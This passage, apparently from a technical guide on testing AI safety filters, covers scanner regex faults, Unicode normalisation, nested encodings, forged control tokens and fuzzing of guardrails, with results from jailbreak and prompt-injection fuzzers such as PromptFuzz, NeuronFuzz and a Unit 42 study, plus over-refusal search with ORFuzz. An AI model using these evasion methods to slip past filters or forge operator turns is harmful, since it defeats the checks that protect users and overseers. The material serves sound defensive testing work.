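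The method also found a fault in Gitleaks, a widely used scanner. For six of the nine credential types it recognised, Gitleaks accepted a credential only if the next character was on a short list that left out commas and closing brackets, so it missed all six when they appeared as function arguments. A third scanner, TruffleHog, was unaffected by context but recognised only six of the ten types when each credential stood alone.

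### Why the hyphen mattered, and a repair that failed

Suppose the shop's vouchers consist of a V and four more characters, each a lower-case letter, a digit or a hyphen. A rule to find them might be

`\bV[a-z0-9-]{4}\b`

The `\b` at each end is a word boundary. It matches only where a word character (a letter, digit or underscore) is next to something else, such as a space, a quotation mark or the end of the text. The rule matches "Vab12" because the final 2 is next to the closing quotation mark. It doesn't match "Vab1-" because neither the hyphen nor the quotation mark is a word character, so there is no boundary between them.

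If the rule instead accepts three or more characters after the V, the software can back up by one character and match "Vab1", so the rule fires but reports an incomplete voucher. This is why three of Mishra's five rules still fired for 84% to 89% of credentials ending in a hyphen, while the two that required an exact length always failed.

Mishra tried two replacements for the final boundary. The first required the next character to be neither a word character nor a hyphen. The second required only that it not be a word character. On the voucher rule they behave like this:

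| Text | Original rule | First repair | Second repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Vab12" | found | found | found |
| "Vab1-" | **missed** | found | found |
| "Vab12-gift" | found | **missed** | found |

The first repair fixed all five rules in all twelve contexts, but it completely broke the two exact-length rules whenever a hyphen followed the credential, a case the original rules had handled correctly. On 292,527 lines of real code, the repaired rules produced the same 67 findings as the originals.

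According to the paper's abstract, rerunning the same battery of contexts caught the bad repair. In the detailed account, however, the first repair passed the battery, and an extra test caught the problem. Mishra added that test after reasoning that a repaired rule might be stricter than the old one. A developer who reran only the tests that had exposed the original fault would have accepted the bad repair.

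The second repair also changes one case that the battery does not cover. The original rule finds a voucher in "Vab1-x" because a letter follows the hyphen, and the repaired rule does not. The change is probably an improvement, since the string is one character too long for a voucher, but the developer should choose the behaviour deliberately and add a test for it.

### Cleaning text without damaging it

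The same visible text can reach a filter as different sequences of characters. An é may be a single character or an e followed by an accent, and the Latin a looks like the Cyrillic а. Normalisation converts such variants to one form before the rules run. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, defines four normalisation forms. Each represents both versions of é the same way, but none changes a Cyrillic а into a Latin a, because they are different letters.

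*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of AI-written text, first replaces lookalike characters using its own table. It then simplifies quotation marks and dashes, removes accents, deletes invisible formatting characters and collapses repeated spaces. The paper describes this sequence as idempotent, meaning that a second pass changes nothing, but whether that is true depends on the table. If the table lists the Cyrillic е but not the Russian letter ё, the first pass leaves ё alone at the lookalike step and later removes its two dots, producing a Cyrillic е. A second pass would turn that into a Latin e. A script could check every character separately for this problem, since Unicode has room for only about 1.1 million, but finding faults that depend on combinations of characters would still require generated text.

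Spotify has described how a function that was supposed to be idempotent but wasn't let people take over accounts. The function reduced each username to a standard form, so that "BigBird" and "bigbird" counted as the same user. For some unusual characters, it gave capital letters on the first pass and lower case only on the second. An attacker could register a name in those characters and request a password reset. The reset page processed the name a second time, so it changed the password of the existing account with the lower-case name.

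The function's tables covered only Unicode 3.2, and it was supposed to reject any newer character. It did so until an upgrade from Python 2.4 to 2.5 removed the error message. Spotify fixed this by running the function twice and refusing any name for which the results differed. The shop could face a similar problem if its filter cleans a message once and other software cleans it again before the model reads it.

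A cleaning step that deleted everything would also be idempotent, so the developer also needs to test that harmless text keeps its meaning. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), a study of instructions hidden in invisible characters, warns that removing every zero-width character can break Indic scripts and emoji that use them to join symbols. Removing accents from Vietnamese customers' messages would turn both "bán" (sell) and "bạn" (you) into "ban". The developer can check for such changes by running ordinary messages in all eight languages through the cleaning step. The rules can still scan an accent-free copy if they also scan the text the model will receive.

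### Decoding in layers

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper on defending AI agents that make payments, reports that its input scanner recognised text disguised with lookalike letters, invisible characters or HTML character codes. The scanner missed base64 and URL encoding, which had to be decoded first. For text encoded more than once, the paper suggests decoding repeatedly until nothing changes and scanning the result each time, but it did not test nested encodings.

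The shop's developer could test them with one property, that the filter blocks every phrase on its list after any sequence of one to three encodings. With base64, URL encoding and HTML codes, there are 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 sequences for each phrase, few enough for a script to try them all.

The filter must scan the original text as well as every decoded layer, because harmless words can look encoded. The eight-letter word "Shipping", for example, is valid base64 and decodes to six meaningless bytes. A filter that scanned only the final decoded version could therefore lose part of an ordinary sentence. The filter also needs a limit on decoded size, because a short compressed message can become enormous when unpacked.

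### Text that imitates control tokens

Chat software uses reserved control tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends and who is speaking. In many open models, the tokenizer also produces a reserved token when that token's text appears in ordinary input. A customer's message or a retrieved web page can therefore imitate a turn from the operator.

One common precaution is to escape incoming text, which means replacing characters that have a special function. Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, tested this with Handlebars, a tool for filling in templates. By default, Handlebars escapes characters that are special in web pages, including angle brackets. Without running a model, Rashidi passed six styles of turn marker through it and checked which came out unchanged. Three styles built from angle brackets were always altered, while Markdown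 headings and labels ending in a colon were always left intact. In the sixth style, a third of the markers came out unchanged. Whether the default offers any protection therefore depends on which markers the model uses.

The tokenizer itself can be held to a stricter standard. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, state the property as

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t,

where E(t) is the set of tokens that the tokenizer produces from t, and C is the set of reserved ones. They audited 256 popular chat tokenizers, and all of them violated the property by default. The usual remedy is a setting that treats special tokens in a message as ordinary text. With the setting on, 56.6% still failed, because it covers only tokens that the model's publisher has labelled as special, and publishers often leave out the markers for tool calls and tool results. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026),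 in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, found the same gap in 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer configurations, which cover 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models.

Yang and colleagues also generated 16,415 altered markers by changing capitals, inserting spaces and invisible characters, using full-width letters and applying the four Unicode normalisation forms. The table shows how many of these produced a reserved token. The last column shows the results of a separate test of how each defence affects the content, using 200 tasks such as copying or counting markers in a harmless text.

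| Defence | Altered markers that produced a reserved token | Tasks answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 8.5% |
| Standard setting | 5.1% | not reported |
| Delete the marker text | 0% | 2.2% |
| Replace it with a placeholder | 0% | 23.0% |
| Replace it with lookalike characters | 0% | 24.1% |
| New tokenizer | 0% | 59.9% |

The 27.3% depends on the mix of alterations, many of which simply garble the marker, so it is not an attack success rate. An attacker needs only one version that works, so the gap between 5.1% and zero matters more than the gap between 27.3% and 5.1%.

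The new tokenizer removes the lookup table that links each marker's text to its reserved token, so message text cannot produce a reserved token. The chat software inserts those tokens by number. The tokenizer's score of zero therefore follows from its design, and the 16,415 trials check only that the code implements that design correctly. The three text filters also scored zero, but they rely on a list of markers, and a different set of alterations might get past them.

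Satisfying the property does not stop prompt injection, because the model can still process the imitation marker as ordinary text and treat it as genuine. When the operator's instructions only stated the task, a forged user turn succeeded 99.9% of the time with the standard tokenizer and 92.8% with the new one. The success rate fell from 33.1% to 7.4% for forged tool results but rose from 46.9% to 68.0% for forged system turns.

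### Generators with the same blind spots

Testers can also check one tokenizer against another. In *TokTier*, Zhang and Cao (2026) built a faster tokenizer that had to produce exactly the same tokens as a reference version. Three of its components took their lists of letters, digits and other character types from Unicode 15.0, while the reference used Unicode 16.0, which classifies about 9,700 characters differently.

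Sixty million checks on synthetic text did not reveal this mismatch, because the generators also used the older tables and so could never produce the affected characters. Two hours of testing on real web text exposed it. A generator that drew evenly from Unicode's whole range would have produced one of the 9,700 about once every 115 characters. Zhang and Cao now read the character types directly from the reference tokenizer.

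They also compare an intermediate result, the places where each tokenizer first splits the text. A wrong split can still produce the right tokens by chance, and comparing the splits exposed a bug that the final tokens did not reliably reveal. The shop's developer could likewise log the cleaned and decoded text as well as the verdict.

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing*, describe the general problem formally. If a generator can produce only some of the valid inputs, the test checks a weaker property:

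∀x: producible(x) ⇒ P(x).

They accept that this is often necessary, but advise testers to make the choice explicitly. A generator can also be inadequate because it produces some inputs too rarely, and *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (2026) presents a software library for proving that a generator's distribution is adequate.

Boundary-mutation testing has a similar limitation, because it takes the credential's format from the rule under test. Mishra assumes that every real credential fits its rule. If the shop's rule matches only sixteen-digit numbers, the generator will never produce a fifteen-digit American Express number, and the filter could let all of them through and still score 100%. To catch this, the developer has to get the formats from the card companies.

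A test can also miss a fault if it takes its expected answer from the code it is testing. Canedo describes a test of an air traffic simulator in which aircraft circle in a holding pattern. A planted error in the speed made the pattern 24% too narrow, far outside the 6% that the test allowed. The test still passed, because it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own function, at the same wrong speed. After Canedo based the expected width on published procedures, the test caught eight more of 46 planted faults. All the measurements come from one system, so the size of the gain may differ on other systems.

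The same thing happened in a filter for agents' actions. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) reports that the filter's developers tested automatically generated rules against a handwritten table, then deleted the table. After that, 49 checks compared the generated rules with themselves and could not fail. The developers replaced these with checks against expected values written by hand.

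In *Bounded Loops* (2026), the software build fails automatically if the code that generates test cases imports, runs or reads the code of the check under test. The paper acknowledges that this cannot guarantee the generator is independent of the check, since the generator could still open a data file containing the check's expected answers. The safeguard also cannot stop a programmer who wrote the rule from building the same sixteen-digit assumption into the generator.

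## Fuzzing learned classifiers

A fuzzer testing a trained classifier can be guided by the classifier's score instead of code coverage. He, Tang and Chen (2026), in *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Social Media*, did this with stance detectors, which label a post as for, against or neutral on a topic. They want to help writers reach people who disagree with them, and they assume that platforms use these labels to decide who sees a post. Their fuzzer, ContentFuzz, looks for rewordings that keep the writer's opinion but change the detector's label. A tester looking for misses in a guardrail filter has almost the same task.

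### The loop with a score in it

The developer could fuzz the shop's classifier, with its blocking threshold of 0.8, like this:

1. Take a message that people have labelled harmful and that the classifier blocks, with a score of 0.97, say. This is the seed.
2. From the messages collected so far, pick the one with the lowest score. At the start there is only the seed.
3. Have a language model write five rewordings of it.
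4. Discard any rewording that is no longer harmful.
5. Score the rest. If one falls below 0.8, save it for a person to review and move on to the next seed. If one scores lower than the message it came from, add it to the collection.
6. Go back to step 2 until the query budget for this seed runs out.

ContentFuzz follows these steps except for step 4. It relies on strict instructions to the rewriting model instead, and He and colleagues checked the meaning only after the search. A guardrail tester should check it during the search, because the easiest way for a rewrite to lower the harm score is to remove the harmful content.

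Even with stance, where this pressure is weaker, some rewordings lost meaning. He and colleagues used another model to judge whether each successful rewording followed from its original, and whether the original followed from the rewording. Across all three datasets, the answer was yes for 93.9% of pairs in the first direction and 90.5% in the second. For English tweets alone, the figures were 80.6% and 66.7%, so about a third of the reworded tweets may have lost part of the original message.

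A language model acting as a judge returns a word instead of a score, but its software may also report the probability of each token in the verdict. ContentFuzz multiplies them:

confidence = p(y₁) × p(y₂) × … × p(yₘ),

where y₁ to yₘ are the tokens. If a judge writes "unsafe" as two tokens with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99, its confidence is 0.94. Some commercial models don't report these probabilities. The tester could then send each message ten times and count the blocks, but that costs ten times as much and is no help when the judge gives the same verdict every time.

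He and colleagues counted only posts that the detector had classified correctly before fuzzing. Fuzzing changed the detector's label on 41% to 91% of those posts, depending on the detector and the dataset. A language model with a plain prompt was the most robust of the four detectors on only one of the three datasets, although the paper describes it as the most robust. On the tweets, it was the easiest to mislead, with 77% of its labels changed. A tester shouldn't assume that a judge model needs less fuzzing than a small classifier.

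### Choosing seeds and changes

*PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024), an early fuzzer for prompt injection, attacked GPT-3.5, which was protected by defensive instructions that people had written for an online game. The fuzzer first changed each of 80 handwritten seed prompts in five ways: expanding it, shortening it, rephrasing it, combining it with another prompt, and writing a similar one. It then spent most of its budget on the 50 seeds whose variants had done best, and more often used the kinds of change that had worked.

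Removing the seed ranking lowered the success rate of the best single prompt from 75% to 41% on one task, but only from 65% to 59% on the other. The ranking uses the success of a seed's variants rather than the seed's own success, because some of the seeds that led to the best prompts had very low success rates themselves.

Favouring productive seeds suits an attacker, who needs only one prompt that works. A tester who did this could use the whole budget on a single weak spot, so the shop's developer should first give every row of the covering array a minimum number of rounds. As a compromise, the fuzzer in *ORFuzz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts seeds into eight safety categories and favours those that have either worked well or had few tries.

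ORFuzz searches for the opposite error, harmless requests that a chat model refuses. On average, 6.98% of its attempts produced a valid case, more than twice the rate of the comparison methods. The shop could look for over-blocking in a similar way, starting from harmless customer messages and keeping rewordings that raise the score. These seeds need human labels as well. When 20 volunteers read a sample from the hard set of OR-Bench, a benchmark of supposedly harmless requests, they judged about half of the sample harmful.

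Ordinary paraphrasing is enough to change many verdicts. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, reworded language models' replies and ran them through six open filters. They counted how often at least one paraphrase moved a reply across the line between safe and unsafe:

| Filter's original rating | Replies whose verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Confidently safe | 0.06% to 0.8% |
| Uncertain | 24% to 83% |
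| Confidently unsafe | 36% to 75% |

The last row probably rests on few replies, since three of its six values are exactly 50%, 60% and 75%. Some paraphrases may also have lost their harmful meaning, because a small, older language model both wrote and checked them. Still, the figures suggest that paraphrasing can get a message past a filter even when the original has a high harm score, and that testers should fuzz confidently blocked messages as well as borderline ones.

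A fuzzer meant to test a filter has to target the filter itself. Yu and colleagues also submitted their best prompts to two commercial services that detect injections, using 20 prompts for each combination of task and target model. At most 5% of the prompts found by fuzzing ordinary GPT-3.5 got past either service, compared with 40% to 90% of those found by fuzzing a version trained to resist injection. Both sets worked against the model they were made for, so success against a chat model is a poor predictor of whether a prompt will pass a separate filter.

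### Substitutes for code coverage

Testers of learned systems have tried three replacements for code coverage:

| Signal | What the fuzzer keeps | Access it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter's score | Variants that move the score towards the wrong verdict | Scores or token probabilities | Can lead back to the same weakness |
| Novelty of the input | Variants unlike those already collected | None | Rewards irrelevant differences |
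| Internal activations | Variants that change selected signals inside the model | The model's parameters | Takes preparation, and the signals may be the wrong ones |

A tester can measure novelty by counting the combinations of language, encoding and carrier that the variants have reached. The tester can also convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and keep variants whose embeddings are far from all the others. Novelty alone does not show whether the filter is close to failing. For example, a soup recipe would be novel in a collection of threats but would not help test whether the filter catches threats.

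Neuron coverage has the same defect. It records which of the model's internal units respond strongly to at least one test, and a test can raise it without having anything to do with safety. Still, *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) found clear differences in neuron coverage between ordinary queries and jailbreaks, and proposed using it to run risky tests first and drop redundant ones.

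Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, therefore measure coverage only along directions related to harm. They run 100 harmful prompts through the model, record its internal state h for each, and find the 64 directions in which those states vary most. For a new prompt x, the activation along direction vⱼ is

fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ),

where μ is the average state for the 100 prompts. In the simplest of their six measures, a test suite covers a direction if at least one prompt's activation exceeds a threshold.

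The team then added different kinds of prompts to a suite of harmful ones. The table gives the average rise in coverage for three chat models on requests from SORRY-Bench. Each column averages several measures.

| Prompts added | Coverage along harm directions | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.7% |
| Rewordings of existing prompts | +1.7% | +7.8% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% |
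| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% |

Neuron coverage rose almost as much for rewordings as for new harmful prompts, and it rose most for harmless prompts. A fuzzer guided by it would fill its collection with near-duplicates and harmless prompts. Wei and colleagues' measure largely avoids this problem, but it depends on the 100 prompts that define the directions and may barely rise for kinds of harm those prompts leave out. Wei and colleagues ran these tests on small chat models that are now old, and did not test separate filters.

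### NeuronFuzz

Internal signals can also steer the search directly. A chat model that refuses nearly everything gives a fuzzer little to work with, because a hopeless attempt and a near miss both end in a refusal. Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronFuzz*, published in August, solve this by reading the model's activations before it replies. They find neurons that respond consistently to harmful requests and train a small classifier on them to produce an alarm score:

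S = σ(w · z + b).

Here z holds the neurons' activations on a common scale, w and b are learned weights, and σ again gives a number between 0 and 1. The score is available as soon as the model has processed the prompt, so the fuzzer doesn't have to wait for a reply.

A jailbreak prompt usually consists of a harmful request inside a template, such as a role-play scenario. The classifier's training data includes 1,000 pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, that share a template, so that the classifier doesn't mistake a template's style for harm. The fuzzer calculates which words in the template affect the alarm score most, has a second model suggest replacements, and keeps the versions that lower the score. It leaves the harmful request unchanged, which largely avoids the problem of mutations changing the prompt's meaning.

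On five open models, NeuronFuzz found a working template for 76% to 100% of 100 harmful questions. LLM-Fuzzer, which judges each attempt by the model's reply, found one for 48% to 100%. When it succeeded, LLM-Fuzzer needed between 180 and 304 replies on average, while NeuronFuzz needed only one, which it used to confirm the result. NeuronFuzz took about half as long per success, a much smaller reduction than in replies, because reading activations and choosing replacements also take time.

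Xu and colleagues also removed parts of the method and ran each version for 100 rounds on GPT-OSS-20B, a model that resists most attacks. The full method succeeded on 99% of the questions. A version with only yes-or-no feedback from the model's replies, and no calculation of which words to change, succeeded on 4%. A version that kept the alarm score but changed words at random succeeded on 21%. The score alone therefore accounts for the rise from 4% to 21%, and this increase is the fairer guide for a tester who can see a filter's score but not its internals.

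Their results also show that an accurate classifier can be a poor guide for a search. With a simpler way of choosing neurons, the alarm score separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well (0.974 against 0.989 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but the success rate on Llama 3.1 fell from 100% to 82%. A filter can also do well on benchmarks but give a fuzzer little guidance, for instance if its score stays at 0.999 until it suddenly drops.

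Xu and colleagues used NeuronFuzz on chat models. It requires access to the model's parameters, so a company that runs an open filter on its own machines could try the same approach on the filter. The alarm score does not measure coverage, though, so a tester cannot infer from a low score how much of the intended input space the search has tried.

### Setting a query budget

Successes tend to come early. In one of the ContentFuzz experiments, half of the successful searches took two rounds or fewer, while the average was 15 because a few took far longer. PromptFuzz had a budget of 150,000 queries for each task, which cost about $30 at 2024 prices, but its results on one task levelled off after roughly 2,000 queries.

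A fuzzer can also abandon weak variants early. PromptFuzz tries each prompt against 150 sets of defensive instructions and stops once the prompt can no longer reach half of the best success rate so far. If the best prompt has beaten 90 of the 150 defences, a new one must beat at least 45. The fuzzer drops a prompt that fails against the first 106, because only 44 remain. The shop's developer could use the same rule when trying one disguise on many harmful messages.

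If the developer uses all 1,920 probes from the pairwise suite as seeds, with a limit of 20 rounds per seed and five rewordings per round, the classifier scores at most 192,000 messages. At PromptFuzz's price per query, that would cost about $38, plus the cost of up to 38,400 requests to the rewriting model. Paying people to review the results is likely to cost more. If the fuzzer finds a possible miss for a third of the seeds, someone has to read 640 messages.

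### Unit 42's 400 variants

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a fuzzing study called *Open, Closed and Broken*. The researchers generated 100 variants of each of four requests about making weapons. They sent all 400 to three chat models and one open-source content filter, none of which they name. The table gives the number of variants out of 100 that they counted as successful.

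| Target | Bomb | Napalm | Ordnance | Torpedo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed chat model | 5 | 16 | 8 | 90 |
| Open chat model 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Open chat model 2 | 20 | 63 | 24 | 75 |
| Content filter | 98 | 99 | 97 | 98 |

Success against the chat models required a reply containing information about the weapon's ingredients, whereas success against the filter required only that it label the variant benign. The last row therefore cannot show that the filter was weaker than the models.

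Unit 42 concludes that the filter is very sensitive to changes in wording, but doesn't report whether it blocked the original requests, which the conclusion depends on. A filter that labelled every message benign would also have scored 100 in each column. Unit 42 doesn't name the filter, so readers can't check whether its policy covers weapons. Akhavani and colleagues avoided this problem in their firewall study by starting only from attacks that every firewall blocked.

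The study also calls its variants "meaning-preserving" but reports no check that they kept the original meaning. Each variant went through up to 50 random operations, which added stock phrases, line breaks or words from the request, or deleted a word. After that many changes, some variants may have been too garbled to convey a request, in which case "benign" was a reasonable label.

All the targets received the same variants, so the chat models' replies can partly show whether the variants that passed the filter still made sense. Of the 100 variants for "torpedo", 90 got ingredients from the closed model and 98 passed the filter, so at least 90 + 98 − 100 = 88 did both. The same calculation with the second open model gives at least 18 for "bomb", 62 for "napalm" and 21 for "ordnance". In total, at least 189 of the 400 variants passed the filter and still made enough sense for a model to answer.

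This does not show that all 189 were real misses. The reply Unit 42 published as an example lists the main components of ordnance, a general description that could also answer a harmless question. Such descriptions may also explain part of the gap between 5 for "bomb" and 90 for "torpedo", if the closed model treated torpedoes as an encyclopaedia topic.

The search made little use of feedback. As Unit 42 describes it, the program finished changing a prompt before sending it to any target, so the results are better evidence of how well random rewording works than of what a guided fuzzer could do. Palo Alto Networks sells a product that filters prompts and responses, which the article recommends at the end, so the company has a commercial interest in finding that a free filter performs badly.

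Unit 42 argues that an attacker who can automate attempts can exploit even a low failure rate, and this argument does not depend on the filter result. To test the filter properly, the researchers could have sent it the four original requests, sent it harmless questions altered in the same way, and had people read a sample of the variants.

### The case against fuzzing language systems

Some practitioners doubt that fuzzing suits language systems. In *Does Fuzzing LLMs Actually Work?*, Sauter writes that fuzzing is "rarely successful" because every application has its own purpose and instructions. A hotel-booking assistant might reject anything that isn't about a trip, so 10,000 stock attacks could all fail without testing how the assistant handles an attack hidden in a booking request. Sauter recommends generating probes for each application. Sauter's employer, Promptfoo, sells a tool that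 does this.

The objection is strongest against fixed lists. In the PromptFuzz experiments, the best of the 80 handwritten prompts beat 21% of the defences on one task, and the best fuzzed prompt beat 65%. But the handwritten prompts together beat 75% of the defences, so even a fixed list was still useful against a 2024 model. Sauter's advice also works well with fuzzing. The shop's developer can place the harmful seeds inside ordinary questions about parcels and refunds, and also send them straight to the classifier, so that a refusal by the assistant doesn't hide the classifier's result.

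Fuzzing a filter usually takes less compute than fuzzing a chat model, because a filter returns a short verdict instead of a long reply. A judge that reasons at length before deciding takes more compute, so a tester may have to fuzz fewer seeds.

Near-duplicates are harder to deal with. Once a fuzzer finds a weakness, it can produce hundreds of variants that all exploit it, so the number of successes is a poor measure of how many weaknesses the filter has. Unit 42's 400 variants came from only four requests. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), which looks for injections hidden in the emails, web pages and documents that an agent reads, deals with this by temporarily patching each weakness as soon as it finds it. It blocks the injected instruction or isolates the source, then continues searching, so it has to find a different route.

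The shop's developer could do the same with a temporary rule. If the classifier allows threats with spaces between the letters, the test software can discard further variants of that kind and use the remaining queries to look for other weaknesses. The rule should apply only during the search, because such a crude rule may also block harmless messages and doesn't fix the classifier itself.

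## Comparing filters, versions and enforcement points

Differential testing can start from unlabelled messages, so the shop's developer could replay last month's 50,000 customer messages through two filters and read only the few hundred on which they disagree. What a disagreement reveals depends on what the developer compares:

| Comparison | Example at the shop | What a disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
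| Two independent filters | The shop's classifier and another company's | At least one is wrong, if both should enforce the same policy |
| Old and new version | The classifier before and after an upgrade | The upgrade fixed an error or introduced one |
| Filter and guarded model | The text the classifier scanned and the text the assistant received | The system has a fault if the difference could change the verdict, even if the filter follows its specification |
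| One policy at several places | The refund limit in the chat tool and in the payment gateway | One place has a fault, or lacks information that the rule needs |

### Which disagreements to read first

Suppose the developer runs the messages and some labelled probes through the current classifier, its new version and another company's filter. Five of the results look like this:

| Input | Current | New | Other company | What to do |
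|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish threat, labelled harmful | block | allow | block | Report it as a new miss; the label settles it |
| Unlabelled help article containing an order to the assistant | allow | allow | block | Read first |
| Customer's question about a kitchen knife | allow | block | allow | Read next, as possible over-blocking |
| Question about the dose of a medicine | allow | allow | block | Read last; the other company's policy bars medical advice |
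| Polite complaint in Vietnamese | block | block | block | Nothing flags it, although all three are wrong |

To rank larger numbers of disagreements, the developer can sort them into groups and give each group a score:

priority = chance that the disagreement is a real fault × harm if it is.

Reading about 20 cases from each group gives a rough estimate of the chance that a case is a real fault. If 6 of 20 newly allowed messages are real misses, 16 of 20 newly blocked ones are over-blocking, and the shop considers a miss 50 times as harmful as over-blocking, the priority scores are 0.3 × 50 = 15 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The newly allowed messages therefore come first, even though fewer of them are faults. Within a group, a fall in the classifier's score from 0.97 to 0.40 deserves attention before a fall from 0.81 to 0.79, which barely crosses the threshold.

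*CorrectGuard* (2026) presents models that may help with the estimate by predicting which of a guardrail's verdicts are wrong. On datasets not used in training, the versions that learned from examples in their prompt did better than always trusting the guardrail, though the gain was smaller for stronger guardrails. One fine-tuned version did worse than always trusting the guardrail in two of three cases.

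### Disagreements that are not bugs

Two filters can disagree because they enforce different policies. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) uses three filters to judge chat replies. Of these, ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, while WildGuard also covers privacy and misinformation. If a reply's only fault is a false rumour, WildGuard can flag it and ShieldGemma can pass it without either making a mistake. The benchmark counts a reply as unsafe when at least two filters flag it, so a reply will normally count as safe if only one filter's policy covers the harm.

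Filters can also define "unsafe" differently within the same category. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had two judges label the same 5,040 replies. One judge was instructed to label a reply unsafe only if it provided the requested harmful content. The other, Llama Guard, could flag any reply that touched on dangerous content, even a refusal that described it. The comparison also exposed a fault in Llama Guard, which labelled 45% of empty replies unsafe, apparently because it judged the user's request instead.

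Aligning the definitions of "unsafe" can remove some disagreements. In *MUSE* (2026), WildGuard and a GPT-5.2 judge agreed on 62.1% of 290 conversations when only full compliance with a harmful request counted as unsafe, and on 77.9% when partial compliance counted too. WildGuard received the plain harmful request instead of the attacker's disguised wording, which may explain some of the remaining disagreement.

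On single messages the same two judges agreed 98.3% of the time, but that figure is less impressive than it looks. A common measure called Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

*MUSE* reports a kappa of 0.65, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 95% agreement, because both judges gave one label to nearly all the replies. The shop would have the same problem because most customer messages are harmless. Two filters could agree on 99% of all messages and still disagree on most of the attacks.

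Agreement should also be reported by topic. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), the average kappa among three judges was 0.84 in one scenario and 0.44 in another. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that the amount of disagreement depends on the safety criterion.

If the filters accept a written policy, the developer should give them all the same one, word for word. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), adding irrelevant details to a policy, such as a version number, changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Even when given identical input, pairs of judges in that study agreed on only 63% to 88% of items.

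### Old and new versions

An average score can hide a drop in one category, as Llama Guard's did for hate speech, and a count of misses can hide changes in individual verdicts. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested filters on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which they should have blocked. A judge that the records list as Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 38 of the 560, and a later run with Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95. The later run missed 72 actions that the earlier one had caught and caught 15 that the earlier one had missed, so 87 verdicts changed even though the number of misses rose by only 57.

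Those runs differed in more than the version. When Yang ran Sonnet 4.6 again and delivered the cases in files, the misses fell to 21, so the rise to 95 probably comes mostly from the new version. But Sonnet 4.6 also went from blocking 6 of the 379 harmless actions to blocking 76, with no recorded change of version. The shop's developer should therefore keep the instructions, batch size and delivery method fixed, and run the old version twice to see how many verdicts change by chance.

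A hosted model's version may also change without notice. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches, but Claude Opus 4.8 completed 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a field recording which model had answered each call. The switch affected 79% of the harmful actions in one of the three test sets and 32% in another, so comparing those sets would partly have meant comparing the two models.

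### What the filter scans and what the model receives

The ZIP and web firewall studies compared a filter with the program behind it. A tool's response can cause a similar mismatch in an agent. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a response contain both plain text and structured data with named fields. The software framework around the agent then selects which parts to pass on.

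In *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, Patodiya (2026) sent 18 fixed responses through four MCP agent frameworks. One response had "deny" in its structured data and "allow" in its text. A program that read the material OpenAI's framework prepared for the model found "allow" under the default settings and "deny" with a documented option switched on. LangChain's framework, with its own option on, passed on both answers, so a reader could at least detect the conflict.

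A filter that checks only the structured field could therefore approve one answer while the model receives the opposite. Patodiya used ordinary programs as readers, so the study doesn't show what a language model would have done. The shop's developer can look for such cases by logging and comparing the text that the filter scanned and the text sent to the model.

The tester needs to decide beforehand which differences could change a verdict or the model's behaviour, because not all of them matter. When Patodiya first checked images, files and other rich content, OpenAI's framework failed 21 checks, but 18 of those failures disappeared once missing optional fields counted as empty.

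Shell commands create the same risk. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) traced policy violations in eight coding agents to 17 causes, including commands that the checker and the shell interpreted differently.

### Oathpost: one policy at four places

Operators often check an agent's actions at several places and expect one policy to have the same effect at each. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, tested this on Oathpost, an agent policy system that Shaw also built. Oathpost can intercept an action at four points:

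- a wrapper around each tool in the agent's own code
- a gateway in front of an MCP tool server
- a proxy that handles the agent's web traffic
- a hook, which is a program that a coding agent runs before each tool call

Each point sends a description of the action to the same central service, which applies the policy and records its decision. Shaw used the wrapper as the baseline. For every case c that another point m could carry, the test required

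outcome at m(c) = outcome at the wrapper(c),

where the outcome includes the decision, the result of every rule and any changes to the action's arguments.

The central service could evaluate 1,540 cases, of which 180 came with Oathpost and 1,360 were generated by Shaw. The generated cases contained values that programs often handle inconsistently, such as very large numbers, unusual Unicode characters and odd spellings of network addresses. These cases had no expected answers, so they could show only whether the enforcement points agreed.

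| Interception point | Compared with the wrapper | Matched | Could not carry | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 345 | 345 | 1,195 | 0 |
| Proxy | 1,173 | 1,173 | 367 | 0 |
| Hook | 347 | 347 | 1,188 | 5 |

All 1,865 comparisons in each run matched. The five cases without a decision each contained an integer with an absolute value of at least 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion). Before contacting the central service, the hook measured the input's size by writing it out with a JSON library. That library rejects such integers because a widely used number format cannot represent all of them exactly. The hook treated any error from the library as a sign that the input was too long, so the action never reached the policy check.

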